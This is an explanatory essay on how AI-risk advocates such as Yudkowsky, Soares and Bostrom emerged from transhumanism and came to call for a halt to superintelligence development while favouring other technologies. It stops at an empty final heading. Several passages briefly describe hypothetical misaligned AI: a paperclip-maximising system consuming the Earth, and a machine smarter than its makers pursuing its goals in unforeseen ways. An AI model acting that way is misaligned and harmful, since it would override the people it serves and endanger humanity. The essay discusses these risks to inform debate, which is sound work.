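# AI risk advocates as technological optimists who make an exception for AI

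## The transhumanist circles where AI safety began

The field of AI safety studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm and how to prevent it. Many of its founders came out of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human minds and bodies. These founders tend to welcome new technology, including kinds that frighten much of the public, but they make an exception for superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every mental task. They do not want anyone to build it under present conditions.

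Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Interviewed for *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Soares said he was still a techno-optimist. He favours nuclear energy, thinks people should be building supersonic passenger jets, and agreed with the interviewer that superintelligence was his one important caveat. MIRI calls for all AI development to stop until someone has worked out how to make the systems safe.

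"The exception" is the view that technological progress is good in general, but building superintelligence under present conditions is not. Accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible and oppose slowing it for safety, say that people who hold this view have betrayed principles the two groups used to share, and many transhumanists agree. Some religious and humanist critics complain that holders of the exception object only to unsafe superintelligence, when they should object to any superintelligence.

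The second complaint draws on a long tradition of stories that treat invention as transgression. Zeus punishes Prometheus for giving humanity fire, God scatters the builders of the tower of Babel, and Victor Frankenstein's creature kills the people Frankenstein loves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, described hubris as the idea that some ambitions are "off-limits and will backfire if pursued". That description combines a prohibition with a prediction of disaster, but the hubris charge against AI depends only on the prohibition. According to that charge, making a mind greater than ours oversteps a proper human limit even if the mind turns out to be safe. Engineers therefore cannot answer it by making the machine safe, as they could with a warning about danger.

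Opponents had long accused transhumanists of hubris. Bostrom quotes the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who said in 1923 that people had greeted every great invention, from fire to flying, as an insult to some god. Bostrom also lists the Greek concept of hubris among the roots of modern opposition to human enhancement. When people from this tradition ask the world not to build one technology, they risk sounding like the critics they spent years answering.

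### Intelligence explosion, alignment and existential risk

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for taking superintelligence seriously in 1965. He reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people need ever make. The argument does not establish how fast each step would follow the one before, and Bostrom noted that transhumanists disagreed about whether to expect any sudden change.

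Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity want it to pursue. The word came into use more than a decade after work on the problem began. Yudkowsky's early name for the goal was Friendly AI, a superintelligence designed from the start to be good for humanity. He argued early on that short lists of rules, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, would have deadly unintended consequences in a superintelligence. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which the journalist Tom Ough (2025) retells in *The Misfit Prodigy*, is a system told to raise a paperclip factory's output. If it can improve itself to pursue that goal, it eventually turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, even without malice.

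In 2002 Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The second half of the definition matters a good deal to transhumanists, because it might count as a catastrophe if humanity survived for a million years but never cured ageing or left the Earth. A permanent ban on advanced technology could therefore be an existential risk too. That may help explain why MIRI wants a stop to last until alignment is solved rather than for ever.

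### The mailing lists and the institutes

The philosopher Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in California in 1992. More, who was born in Britain, changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself to keep improving. The two coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and More's principles for the movement included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list was perhaps more important, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The circle called itself the Extropians and argued about life extension, colonies on Mars, artificial intelligence and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them).

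Several participants reappear in the later dispute. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer, wrote transhumanist manifestos and became the institute's president. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, analysed what would happen to an economy that could copy human minds into computers. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, studied how such copying might work. Yudkowsky, who had left school and taught himself, joined at 15 or 16, as More recalled for The Last Invention, and took part at night so his parents would not find out. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was also on the list, so the circle produced people who build AI as well as people who warn against it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who projects exponential growth in computing far into the future, brought similar ideas to a mass readership with *The Age of Spiritual Machines*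 (1999).

Bostrom and the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. The Extropians leaned libertarian, and Bostrom and Pearce wanted an organization that would cover the whole political spectrum and that academics could respect. According to Bostrom, the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005.

Yudkowsky meanwhile set up narrower venues for people whose main interest was superintelligence. He wrote a set of principles for Singularitarians, people who expect smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world and work to bring that about. The first email on the SL4 list went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky explained in a post to the Extropians that a person's shock level was supposed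 to measure which technologies they could take in stride, not how many they had heard of. Two bloggers, Rudolf and Florence, trace the AI safety movement to this list and point out that its members were aiming for an intelligence explosion at the time.

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which became MIRI in 2013, by its own account first aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky changed his mind about that goal within about three years. The investor Peter Thiel later became an important funder. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who then as now aimed to build human-level AI, was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010.

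Bostrom gave these ideas a base in academia in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist. He soon hired Sandberg, whose *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is an insider's history that he concedes is neither unbiased nor complete. Sandberg recalls that the institute's first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, not AI. Around 2010 the staff concluded that enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). The university closed the institute in April 2024.

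### What they hoped for

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) shows the values that people in these circles shared, whatever they later concluded about AI. In the fable, a kingdom must feed a dragon tens of thousands of people every day, and over the centuries its people have come to accept the tribute. The king builds railways to deliver the victims efficiently, and his adviser on morality declares that the finitude of life is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. A small boy whose grandmother was taken to the dragon replies that the dragon is bad. Engineers then spend twelve years building a missile and use it to kill the dragon.

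The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing. His moral is that the reasons for killing the dragon apply equally to ending ageing, and that about 70 people die for every minute of delay. He took the adviser's phrases mostly verbatim from living opponents of life extension, citing the bioethicist Leon Kass.

Near the end of the story, a week before the planned launch, the chief scientist reports that her team has checked everything three times and is ready to fire. Launching that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back some four years. The king thinks for almost an hour and orders her to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, four years come to about 146 million deaths, so the extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by roughly half a percentage point. After the dragon falls, the king grieves that the project started so late, but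 he never regrets the last week of checks. Bostrom could treat delay from complacency as a moral disaster and still approve of a delay that makes success likelier. The king could have built a second missile after a miss, whereas people who make an exception for AI believe that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

Yudkowsky argued for the same values more plainly in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), which described transhumanism as "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound". Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to pull a six-year-old off a railway track and to cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating disease. If the reason is that life and health are good, it applies equally to a person of 95 or 120, and anyone who disagrees must explain at what age life stops being good and why. He applied the same reasoning to intelligence. If it is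 right to protect a boy from a disease that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it is also right to raise his sister's from 110 to 120, provided that there are no bad side effects. It does not matter whether the remedy is a stretcher, penicillin or a technology not yet invented.

Yudkowsky's current request for a special exception for AI conflicts with that sentence less than it seems to. His rule is that more life, health and intelligence are worth having, in any quantity. It forbids people to reject a remedy because it is new or strange, but it does not require them to use one they expect to kill the patient. Whether superintelligence would do that is a question of fact, and transhumanists who agree with every line of the essay can disagree about it.

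Opponents of transhumanism notice that AI risk advocates have kept their transhumanist values even though their policy on AI has changed. A reviewer in Arc takes the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seriously but "very much" disagrees with both authors' transhumanist commitments.

### Why the worry arose there

People have to believe superintelligence is possible before they worry about it, and around 2000 few people outside transhumanist circles gave it much thought. The Extropians had been discussing it for years. They knew Good's argument and the 1993 prediction by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Hanson, writing to the list in 1998, described transhumanism itself as a forecast that new technologies would probably change the world so much within a few centuries that we or our descendants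 would in many ways no longer be human. People who expect a technology to work have reason to ask what it will do. Bostrom observed that opponents of enhancement feared its success more than its failure, and some transhumanists came to fear success too in the case of AI.

They also had a precedent in nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler, another Extropian, argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines could one day assemble objects atom by atom, and that year he co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology and its dangers. Drexler wanted the technology he warned about, and the Singularity Institute took much the same attitude to AI in its early years.

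They also thought about the future on a very large scale. If humanity might spread through space and last for millions of years, extinction would mean losing far more than the lives of everyone now alive. In Sandberg's summary, Bostrom concluded in 2003 that humanity ought to take far more care about risk, because so much lies ahead and a short delay would lose so little by comparison. The Transhumanist Declaration, in the version that Bostrom reprints with his history, accordingly lists reducing existential risks among its urgent priorities, alongside preserving life and health.

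The same history contains an early form of the exception. Three bioethicists had proposed treating inheritable genetic modification of humans as a crime against humanity. Bostrom rejected the idea for therapies that improve health or memory. But he thought it could be a crime against humanity to create something that could destroy the human race, "such as a superintelligent machine", without thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features. In 2005, a leading transhumanist was already treating superintelligence differently from enhancement, though he asked for safeguards rather than an enforced, open-ended stop to the development of more capable general AI.

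All this explains why these people asked the question so early, but not why they answered it as they did. More, Vita-More, Kurzweil and Goertzel knew the same arguments and still want superintelligence, and More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were debating the matter online as recently as January 2026, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

### Founders who came from elsewhere

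Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, overstated the Extropians' influence when he told The Last Invention that all of today's talk of superintelligence and AI risk descends from them. Good wrote decades before the Extropians existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a timeline of significant early arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe that ends in 1993, seven years before the Singularity Institute opened. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up developments in AI, nanotechnology and genetics alike, a much broader renunciation than an exception for AI alone.

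Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent academics in AI safety, came from mainstream computer science. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook of the field. Its third edition, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky, and in 2013 Russell gave the keynote address at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in Oxford. Academics and transhumanists were in contact by then, but Russell had not started from the mailing lists. Toby Ord, one of the institute's early researchers, came to it through moral philosophy, after Peter Singer's arguments about the duty to help distant strangers persuaded him to give away most of what he earned. Soares began with charter cities, new jurisdictions where people could try out other forms of government.

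## From plans to build Friendly AI to calls for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky spent his late teens and early twenties trying to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, and he now wants governments to ban anyone from building it. Most of the evidence for his early efforts comes from autobiographical blog posts he wrote in 2008. He was writing from memory and had come to think his younger self foolish, so he may have overstated the change, but some of his plans and emails from the time survive and largely support his account.

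### Builders and obstructors

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled growing up with scientists and engineers as the good guys, because they had raised living standards since the Dark Ages. On the other side he saw the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth and steam engines. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He especially despised people who tried to take a position between the two sides, announcing that technology has risks as well as benefits and setting up committees to display their caution.

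He supported this with an argument about drug approval. Thalidomide caused malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been slow to approve it. But by the estimate Yudkowsky cited, the FDA's longer approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones. Those figures don't include the effect of drugs that companies never develop because approval takes too long and costs too much.

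One reader of the post pointed out that this calculation omits the quack remedies that nobody submits for approval because they could never pass. Another said that an unsafe steam engine in 1800 might have killed a few dozen people, and that the historical record cannot reflect how much more destructive technology has become since. The second objection matters more for AI, because the worst mistake might kill everyone.

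Yudkowsky has never given up the argument about drugs. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, from the same series, he wrote that technophiles were more or less correct about the awful consequences of regulation. He had only become more sympathetic to technophobes' views on technophilia.

### The race against nanotechnology

In 1997 or 1998 Yudkowsky joined an argument about molecular nanotechnology, the atom-by-atom manufacturing that Drexler had described. Some enthusiasts thought hostile nanomachines would be easy to defend against, and talked of unassailable walls made of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. He added that nobody could secure even a computer network, where the defenders can observe and control every bit. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the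 first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive.

He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. He admitted in 2008 that he had already been planning to build AI as fast as possible, and that the danger only gave him a new reason.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He named AI as the best route to the Singularity, which he defined as the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and nanotechnology as the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. Programmers would first write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. He set a deadline of 2010 and thought 2005 would be better. He also told supporters to be ready to fight any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they lost. He wrote that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

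At the time, he saw no danger in the AI itself. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructed the argument that had satisfied him in 1997. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every action has zero value, so that possibility adds nothing to any action's expected value. People could therefore safely act as if life has meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to discover what that meaning was, so he thought people should build a superintelligence that could.

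The argument assumes that any mind clever enough to work out what is right will feel bound to do it, and Yudkowsky had not noticed he was assuming this. If the assumption is false, there is another case to consider, in which the machine is indifferent to things that matter a great deal to people. The value of building it is then hugely negative and does not cancel out. The assumption still has defenders. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, written shortly before Yudkowsky's 2025 book came out, argues that repeated self-improvement would necessarily lead to "Superwisdom" and not to a machine that pursues human extinction.

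### From a backup plan to "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky first became less confident because of what seemed to him a small point. By his account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him in 2000 that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could have ignored this, since by his own reasoning nothing would be wrong in that case. But Brian Atkins was paying for the Singularity Institute and presumably did not want to die, and Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a project he would not regret funding. So he began to work out how a programmer might write a morality into an AI, as a fallback in case it failed to discover one for itself.

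That work became Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document on how to design a benevolent AI. In it he analysed how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's, and how far those differences would depend on its designers' decisions. He still meant to start coding as soon as there was money. In an announcement carried by the Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he said the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI itself. He had dropped the assumption that AI could not be dangerous but kept nearly all the plans he had based on it. He later blamed this on having changed his mind gradually, which meant he never had to admit one big mistake and so never stopped to rethink everything that followed from it.

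Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the full admission to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and worked out what they would have done. He had accepted for some time that a project like his could fail, but he had not felt that the failure could actually happen and kill him. He now saw that a team could follow the rules of science, mean well and be the best candidate, and still get everyone killed. He decided that he could only have been saved by refusing to go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe.

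That rule puts the burden of proof on the builder, whereas his argument about the FDA had put it on the regulator. By his own figures, applying it to medicines would be ruinous. He adopted it only for superintelligence, and his opinions about other technologies changed little. At this stage he applied the rule only to his own work. He still intended to build a superintelligence once he knew how, and he was not asking any government to stop other people from building one.

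### What a Friendly AI should want

Yudkowsky still had to say what a Friendly AI should try to achieve. In 2004 he proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which he first called Collective Volition. He began with the example of Fred, who asks for one of two boxes because he believes it holds a diamond. If the diamond is in the other box, a helper who hands over the box Fred asked for hasn't given him what he wanted.

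Under CEV, an AI would make the same kind of correction for humanity as a whole. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. It would need more agreement to steer people into a narrower future. Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to give the AI their own moral code, because that would preserve their generation's errors and in effect let them rule everyone else.

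Nobody knows how to compute CEV. People's wishes might not converge even with perfect information, and the answer could depend on details of the extrapolation that the programmers would still have to choose. CEV also specifies only a target. Engineers would still need a way to make a machine pursue it, and Yudkowsky came to regard this as the harder problem.

### A small team, and its rivals

The plan in these years was for a small group of exceptional people to solve the theory and then build the first superintelligence themselves. Yudkowsky thought that the first AI able to improve itself quickly might decide the outcome for everyone, so it had to be friendly. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the institute's case in his post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute argued that people value only a tiny subset of the things that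 are possible, so an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would essentially wipe out humanity unless someone took great care over its goals. In the same post, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

The institute's stated mission became less ambitious over time, according to the tax filings that Timelines collects. Until 2006, the mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. From 2010, it was to develop the theory of such an AI. From 2013, it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research and advice and, only "as necessary", by building that intelligence.

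Shane Legg, another former Extropian, told Yudkowsky in 2008 that the plan would probably fail. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg argued that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also argued that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would not finish first. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was not a module to add later, since the whole design was about doing the right thing. He advised researchers to ignore their rivals, because a shorter schedule would not make the problem easier. Legg replied that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods would probably have no effect on the future, and another reader said that in that case everyone was doomed.

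Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later. Two of the institute's donors, Peter Thiel and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, were among its early investors. When Google bought the company for $400 million in 2014, DeepMind made it a condition that Google set up an AI ethics board, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, later credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had sat in on a 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the institute's work, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

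Many of the people building advanced AI agree with Yudkowsky that superintelligence could kill everyone. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that someone will build superintelligence regardless, so careful people should lead. The young Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about nanotechnology. He thought it was dangerous and on its way, so the right people had to build superintelligence before it arrived.

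Yudkowsky rejected that reasoning in 2002, arguing that the most careful competitor may still not be careful enough. If no one is close to solving alignment, the race only determines who makes the fatal mistake. The builders have the better case if a team with a modest lead could solve it, or if no government could enforce a halt. Legg was right at least about who would get ahead, since the most capable systems have come from companies that never had the complete theory of friendliness Yudkowsky wanted first.

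### Despair, then politics

After 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, concentrated on the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and behave. In 2017 it put its main effort into a new line of alignment research that involved more engineering. Three years later Soares reported that this work had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

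On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI would now pursue "death with dignity". His pessimism was real, though the date allowed readers to treat the post as a joke. Since he thought survival very unlikely, he suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved the odds, even if the odds stayed close to zero. He also warned them against desperate schemes that depended on convenient assumptions.

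*AGI Ruin*, which followed in June, lists more than forty reasons why he expected efforts to align general AI to fail, including that humanity would get only one real try. Several of the reasons concern deep learning, the method behind all leading AI systems. Engineers build such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they cannot tell from the numbers what its aims are. He had already thought alignment extremely difficult even for a machine whose makers understood every part. His standards had fallen a long way since CEV, and he wrote that he would now accept a plan for a powerful AI if it had less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people.

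In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in Time magazine that this was far too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He said he might have allowed AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop even that exception if it complicated matters.

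Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained the institute's change of course in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had long thought a technical solution more likely than an international ban, which would be very hard to agree on and enforce. By 2023 it had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Political efforts seemed more promising than before, because the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI had predicted. Bourgon still thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of nothing more likely to work. If governments would not agree to a ban, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down AI projects later.

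Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update, writing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and laboratories would do more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. MIRI went ahead anyway. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the institute's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that the shutdown would have to last "a very long time".

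### The proposed treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to win support for this policy. They want the computing power that could train or run more capable AI gathered in places where inspectors from several countries can watch it. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Leading companies use hundreds of thousands of such chips. Governments would also ban publishing research into more powerful and efficient AI methods, since better methods would let a smaller cluster do the same work. If a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, the signatories would have to be ready to use force against its data centres.

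In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a fuller draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Outside estimates put the training run for GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the proposed limit.

MIRI has been vaguer about when the halt should end. It wants the halt to last until humanity's understanding has "drastically changed" and the systems are secure against malicious or careless users, but Bourgon conceded that regulators might struggle to tell when that point had come. Without a test for ending it, the halt could easily continue after it was no longer needed, which is a serious weakness in a proposal from people who think it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

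Yudkowsky and Soares both think that humans at their current level of ability should not attempt alignment, and that smarter humans, whether enhanced biologically or copied into computers, should work it out later. Yudkowsky held a favourable view of enhancement well before he called for a halt. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, if someone would provide at least $100 million a year and settle the legal problems with the FDA. He turned to AI partly because nobody would do this.

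Yudkowsky's ultimate goal has changed much less than his policy. He wanted superintelligence in 1996 and, going by what he and MIRI have published as of late 2026, he still wants it, but after a worldwide halt that neither expects to be short. He has changed his mind about how hard alignment is and how much time is left to solve it. As late as 2008 he also doubted that governments could do anything sensible about Friendly AI, but he now depends on them to prevent disaster.

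### Whether the reversal counts against him

Critics can point to Yudkowsky's poor record of prediction. In a January 2001 email, he accepted 2008 as his expected date for the Singularity, with a range up to 2020, and called 2025 "ridiculously far" beyond it. He had brought the date forward because he believed he had figured out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and because nanotechnology seemed to be moving faster than he had expected. He was wrong about both, and for years he also doubted neural networks, the approach that eventually succeeded. Clara Collier, reviewing the 2025 book for Asterisk magazine, complained that Yudkowsky's conclusions had not changed at all since 2008, even though the technology had changed completely.

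Yudkowsky disowned his early forecasts long ago, telling readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His defenders at MIRI say his guesses about timing and methods never mattered to the main argument. In their analogy, a spectator can be confident that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict any of its moves.

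Yudkowsky can fairly say that he changed his mind in response to evidence, but this is truer of the later changes than of the first. His admission in 2002 came from thinking harder about designs that nobody had built, not from an experiment. His turn to politics followed actual events, including the failure of his own institute's research, but even that evidence is open to dispute. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, in which case their failure is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. Deep learning is also mixed evidence. It makes systems harder to inspect, but Collier noted that it trains them on human writing, which may give them something of human values.

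Yudkowsky's old forecasts are stronger evidence against his near-certainty that everyone will die than against the policy he draws from it. In 2001 he was sure of a long chain of reasoning about machines that did not exist, and it was wrong. He is just as sure of another such chain now, and readers have good reason to discount his confidence. But the case for a halt does not depend on that confidence, because someone who put the chance of extinction at one in ten could still want a halt if the losses from waiting were small enough.

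## Why holders of the exception reject the charge of hubris

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt because they think nobody should build a superintelligence until they know how to make it work. They would drop the objection once the engineering was sound, unlike someone who thinks that nobody should ever build one. They hope that someone eventually will, so they cannot also believe that doing so oversteps a proper human limit.

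Holders of the exception do accuse AI companies of overconfidence, which people often call hubris. But a surgeon can be overconfident about an operation that is proper to attempt, and more skill would fix that. The hubris charge is that the attempt itself is improper, however skilled the person making it.

### A universe without a guardian

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his early mistakes to never having really believed that things could go irreversibly wrong. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. As a child he did not expect God to fetch him a lemonade, but he did expect God to step in before anything too horrible happened. He kept some of that expectation after he lost his religion.

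To get rid of it, Yudkowsky used Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The game can in principle run any computation, so a large enough grid could contain thinking creatures. If the rules lead to a tyrant who tortures innocent people and dies happy, nothing prevents it, because the rules refer only to cells. He argued that our own universe works the same way, with the laws of physics in place of the rules.

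In Yudkowsky's view, no knowledge is forbidden and no ambition is too high, because the universe has no god to take offence or to make allowances for honest mistakes. Zeus, by contrast, punished Prometheus regardless of how well people used the fire. Yudkowsky also thought a whole planet could face a problem too hard for it, just as a twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to escape death.

He then turned the argument on his fellow atheists. Many of them, he wrote, treat democracy or technology as sacred by assuming it cannot lead to anything really bad. They suppose that technology has done too much good for a single invention to outweigh it all, but he asked who would stop such an invention from appearing.

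That may be true of some optimists, but others argue from the record of past inventions, which is evidence and requires no faith in a guardian. The essay also shows only that catastrophe is possible, and Yudkowsky claimed little more. He thought people who could not imagine a lawful universe in which the worst happens were not yet ready to argue about how likely it was.

He ended with the hope that people might one day build a superintelligence that creates a fairer future, in which children might still burn a finger but would never be run over by a car. The essay answers people who say he has become afraid of technology, but it gives religious critics more to complain about, because they object to this kind of ambition.

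### Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their most detailed example of good engineering in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built what was arguably the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a rackets court at the University of Chicago. High-school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked many of the 45,000 graphite blocks. One control rod was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. The reactor had no containment building, and the physicist who hosted the project avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

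The pile did not melt down, because Fermi understood it. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each round of splitting is smaller than the last, and grows exponentially if each is larger. Fermi raised the ratio between successive rounds to 1.0006. He announced in advance which withdrawal of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the pile would have exploded if he had raised the ratio by another 0.65%.

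Yudkowsky and Soares credit Fermi's success to "understanding, not … safety theater". They do not condemn him on principle for meddling with the atom, or for working without inspectors and rulebooks, as someone who trusted in procedure would. They want AI developers to understand their systems as Fermi understood his, and they think developers are very far from doing so.

Other engineers take the same attitude for granted. *AI safety mindset*, a page on the alignment research site Alignment Forum, begins with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's observation that engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security specialists think about how to make them fail. An intelligent attacker will look for any flaw in a computer system, and a machine smarter than its makers might find ways of pursuing its goal that they never foresaw. People don't assume that a security specialist who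 refuses to approve a bank's software is against computers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds the example of space probes, which engineers usually cannot reach for repairs after launch.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Fermi could have been wrong about the reactor. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb thought that one of the two forms of lithium in it would be inert, and the bomb exploded with three times the expected force. A similar surprise in 1942 might have made part of Chicago uninhabitable. They still don't condemn Fermi's gamble, because it could not have destroyed humanity and because nobody then knew how close Germany was to a bomb.

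But if expert understanding can fail like that, it is hard to say how much understanding would be enough when everyone's life is at stake. MIRI has not specified a test for ending the halt it proposes. If no achievable engineering could satisfy an engineering objection, the objection would work in practice as a taboo, even if the people raising it did not intend one. This is the most serious reason to doubt their description of themselves, and they could largely remove it by saying what evidence would satisfy them.

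Their proposed ban on publishing research into more powerful AI also seems to conflict with the idea that no knowledge is forbidden. They can reply that governments keep bomb designs secret without thinking physics sinful, which is a fair answer if the ban is temporary.

### "Are you anti-technology?"

In *Are you anti-technology?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not. They publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics, the enhancement of human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. They think that if a mad invention endangers only customers who knowingly accept the risks, it is those customers' business.

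They even applaud London's decision to burn enormous amounts of coal as it industrialised, because industry raised the standard of living for everyone. By their account, the smoke caused a great deal of lung cancer, including among people who had never agreed to the risk. They therefore say that scope, rather than consent, separates superintelligence from the technologies they accept. Building superintelligence would gamble with the whole species, and they think the gamble is worse because the field is so immature.

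Few people who distrust technology in general would defend London's smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some of their pro-technology opinions are unpopular with the readers they expect, so they are less likely to have adopted them to please those readers. The opinions could still help them persuade technologists, which they also need to do. Better evidence of sincerity is that Yudkowsky defended cryonics, enhancement and faster drug approval long before he called for a halt to AI development.

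### The argument about "technology" as a category

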